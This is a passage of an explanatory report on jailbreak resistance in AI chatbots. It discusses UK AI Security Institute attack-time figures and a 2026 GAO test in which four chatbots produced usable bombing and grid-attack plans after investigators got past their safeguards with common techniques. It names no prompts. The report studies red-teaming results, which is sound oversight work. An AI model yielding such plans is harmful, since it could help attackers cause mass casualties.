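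The institute's Xander Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough" measure. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives other comparisons that show how uneven the protection is:

| What differed | Better protected | Less protected |
|---|---|---|
| The subject, with the same model | About 5 hours for biological misuse | About 10 minutes for other harmful requests |
| The company | About 5 hours | About 30 minutes |

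The subject of a request matters partly because companies build some filters for only one kind of danger, and partly because it is easier to be strict about a subject with few harmless uses than about emails or code. A company can therefore report truthfully that its model withstood hundreds of hours of attack while users post screenshots of the same model saying something vile. Davies thinks this is one reason outsiders find the evidence so confusing.

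More intelligent models were not much harder to break. In a public competition, the models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. The institute found that safeguards improved mainly where companies had spent time and money on them. It expects attackers to improve too. Davies told researchers that the field was "a long way from cracking it".

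### The attack plans of 2026

In spring 2026, GAO investigators posed as ordinary users and asked Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini to help plan attacks in the United States. They randomly assigned each chatbot one of two scenarios, a bombing meant to kill many people or an attack on the electrical grid. Each chatbot produced usable plans with specific targets in less than 12 hours, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Every chatbot's safeguards reacted at some point, but the investigators got past them with common techniques.

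Most of the tests in 2023 stopped once the model had answered, but GAO's investigators also visited sites and consulted experts, including the commander of a bomb squad, to see whether the plans could work. They found errors. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) mentions misplaced roads in one plan and walls that would have hidden the targets in another. Nobody carried out a plan, so the evidence on whether the plans could work is expert judgment.

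Account monitoring did little to help. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that one chatbot locked the investigators' account, but only after providing the information. Another deleted parts of a conversation about the grid, possibly by mistake.

*AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (ABC News, 2026) reports that all four companies whose models GAO tested said they had strengthened their safeguards since the test. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester could get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. Google pointed out that the test used earlier models. OpenAI welcomed the findings and acknowledged that work remained. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. It also noted that GAO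 had used a paid American account, a type of account the company treats as lower risk and moderates differently.

SpaceXAI's point about the account offers little reassurance, since a terrorist in the United States can also pay for a subscription. The companies' most serious objection, that GAO had no comparison group trying to do the same with a search engine, is a fair criticism of any claim about uplift. GAO says the information was not new, but that the chatbots combined it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Some saving of time is plausible, but without a comparison group, "weeks or months" is an estimate.

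GAO also tested each chatbot only once and did not reveal which one wrote which plan, so the results can't be used to rank the companies or to say how often such an attempt would succeed. But all four attempts succeeded, which makes it unlikely that the safeguards usually stop a determined person on these subjects. If the safeguards stopped half of such attempts, all four would have succeeded only about 6% of the time.

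### How both results can be true

The British and American tests covered different subjects, which is why the British figures seem to show safeguards getting much stronger while the American test found that they fail against well-known tricks. The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours was for biological misuse, which companies guard against most heavily, while GAO asked about bombs and the electrical grid. The British institute had broken one model in about 10 minutes on subjects outside biology, so GAO's success with common techniques is roughly what one would expect from the British results.

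The times also measure different things. The institute timed how long an expert took to find a working jailbreak. GAO's 12-hour limit covered the whole process of getting a plan, and much of that time may have been spent asking about the plan rather than defeating the safeguards. The institute's seven hours and GAO's 12 therefore don't show that the safeguards on GAO's chatbots took longer to defeat.

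A safeguard can also become 40 times harder to beat and still fail every time against a team that has a day to work on it. Seven hours is enough to discourage someone who is merely curious, and a beginner would probably need far longer than the institute's experts. But a person planning a mass killing may be willing to spend weeks. Against that person, the extra hours help mainly if the company uses them to notice the attempt and close the account before the model gives the answer. None of the four companies did this in GAO's test.

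Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the test, plans to hold hearings in early 2027 and wants to block the release of models without adequate safeguards. Congress would then have to define "adequate". A law requiring that no expert could ever break a model would have blocked every system the institute tested. Requiring models to withstand expert attack for a minimum number of hours would be achievable, but each subject would need its own minimum, and the test would have to be repeated as attackers learned.

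### How long the protection lasts

None of these layers works on an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it. Removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it, shows some promise, but the UK AI Security Institute considers it unclear how precisely this can work in practice.

Open-weight models are also catching up with closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A hacker who can't get help from the best closed model may therefore get similar help within a year from an open-weight model, whose use nobody can monitor.

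Strong safeguards on closed models still give defenders months to prepare, a period the institute calls an "adaptation buffer". In that time, defenders can use a new model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers get an equally capable one. Anthropic tried to use the time this way by releasing Mythos Preview early to selected partners. Software companies can often repair a flaw in a few weeks, but an electrical substation takes much longer to protect.
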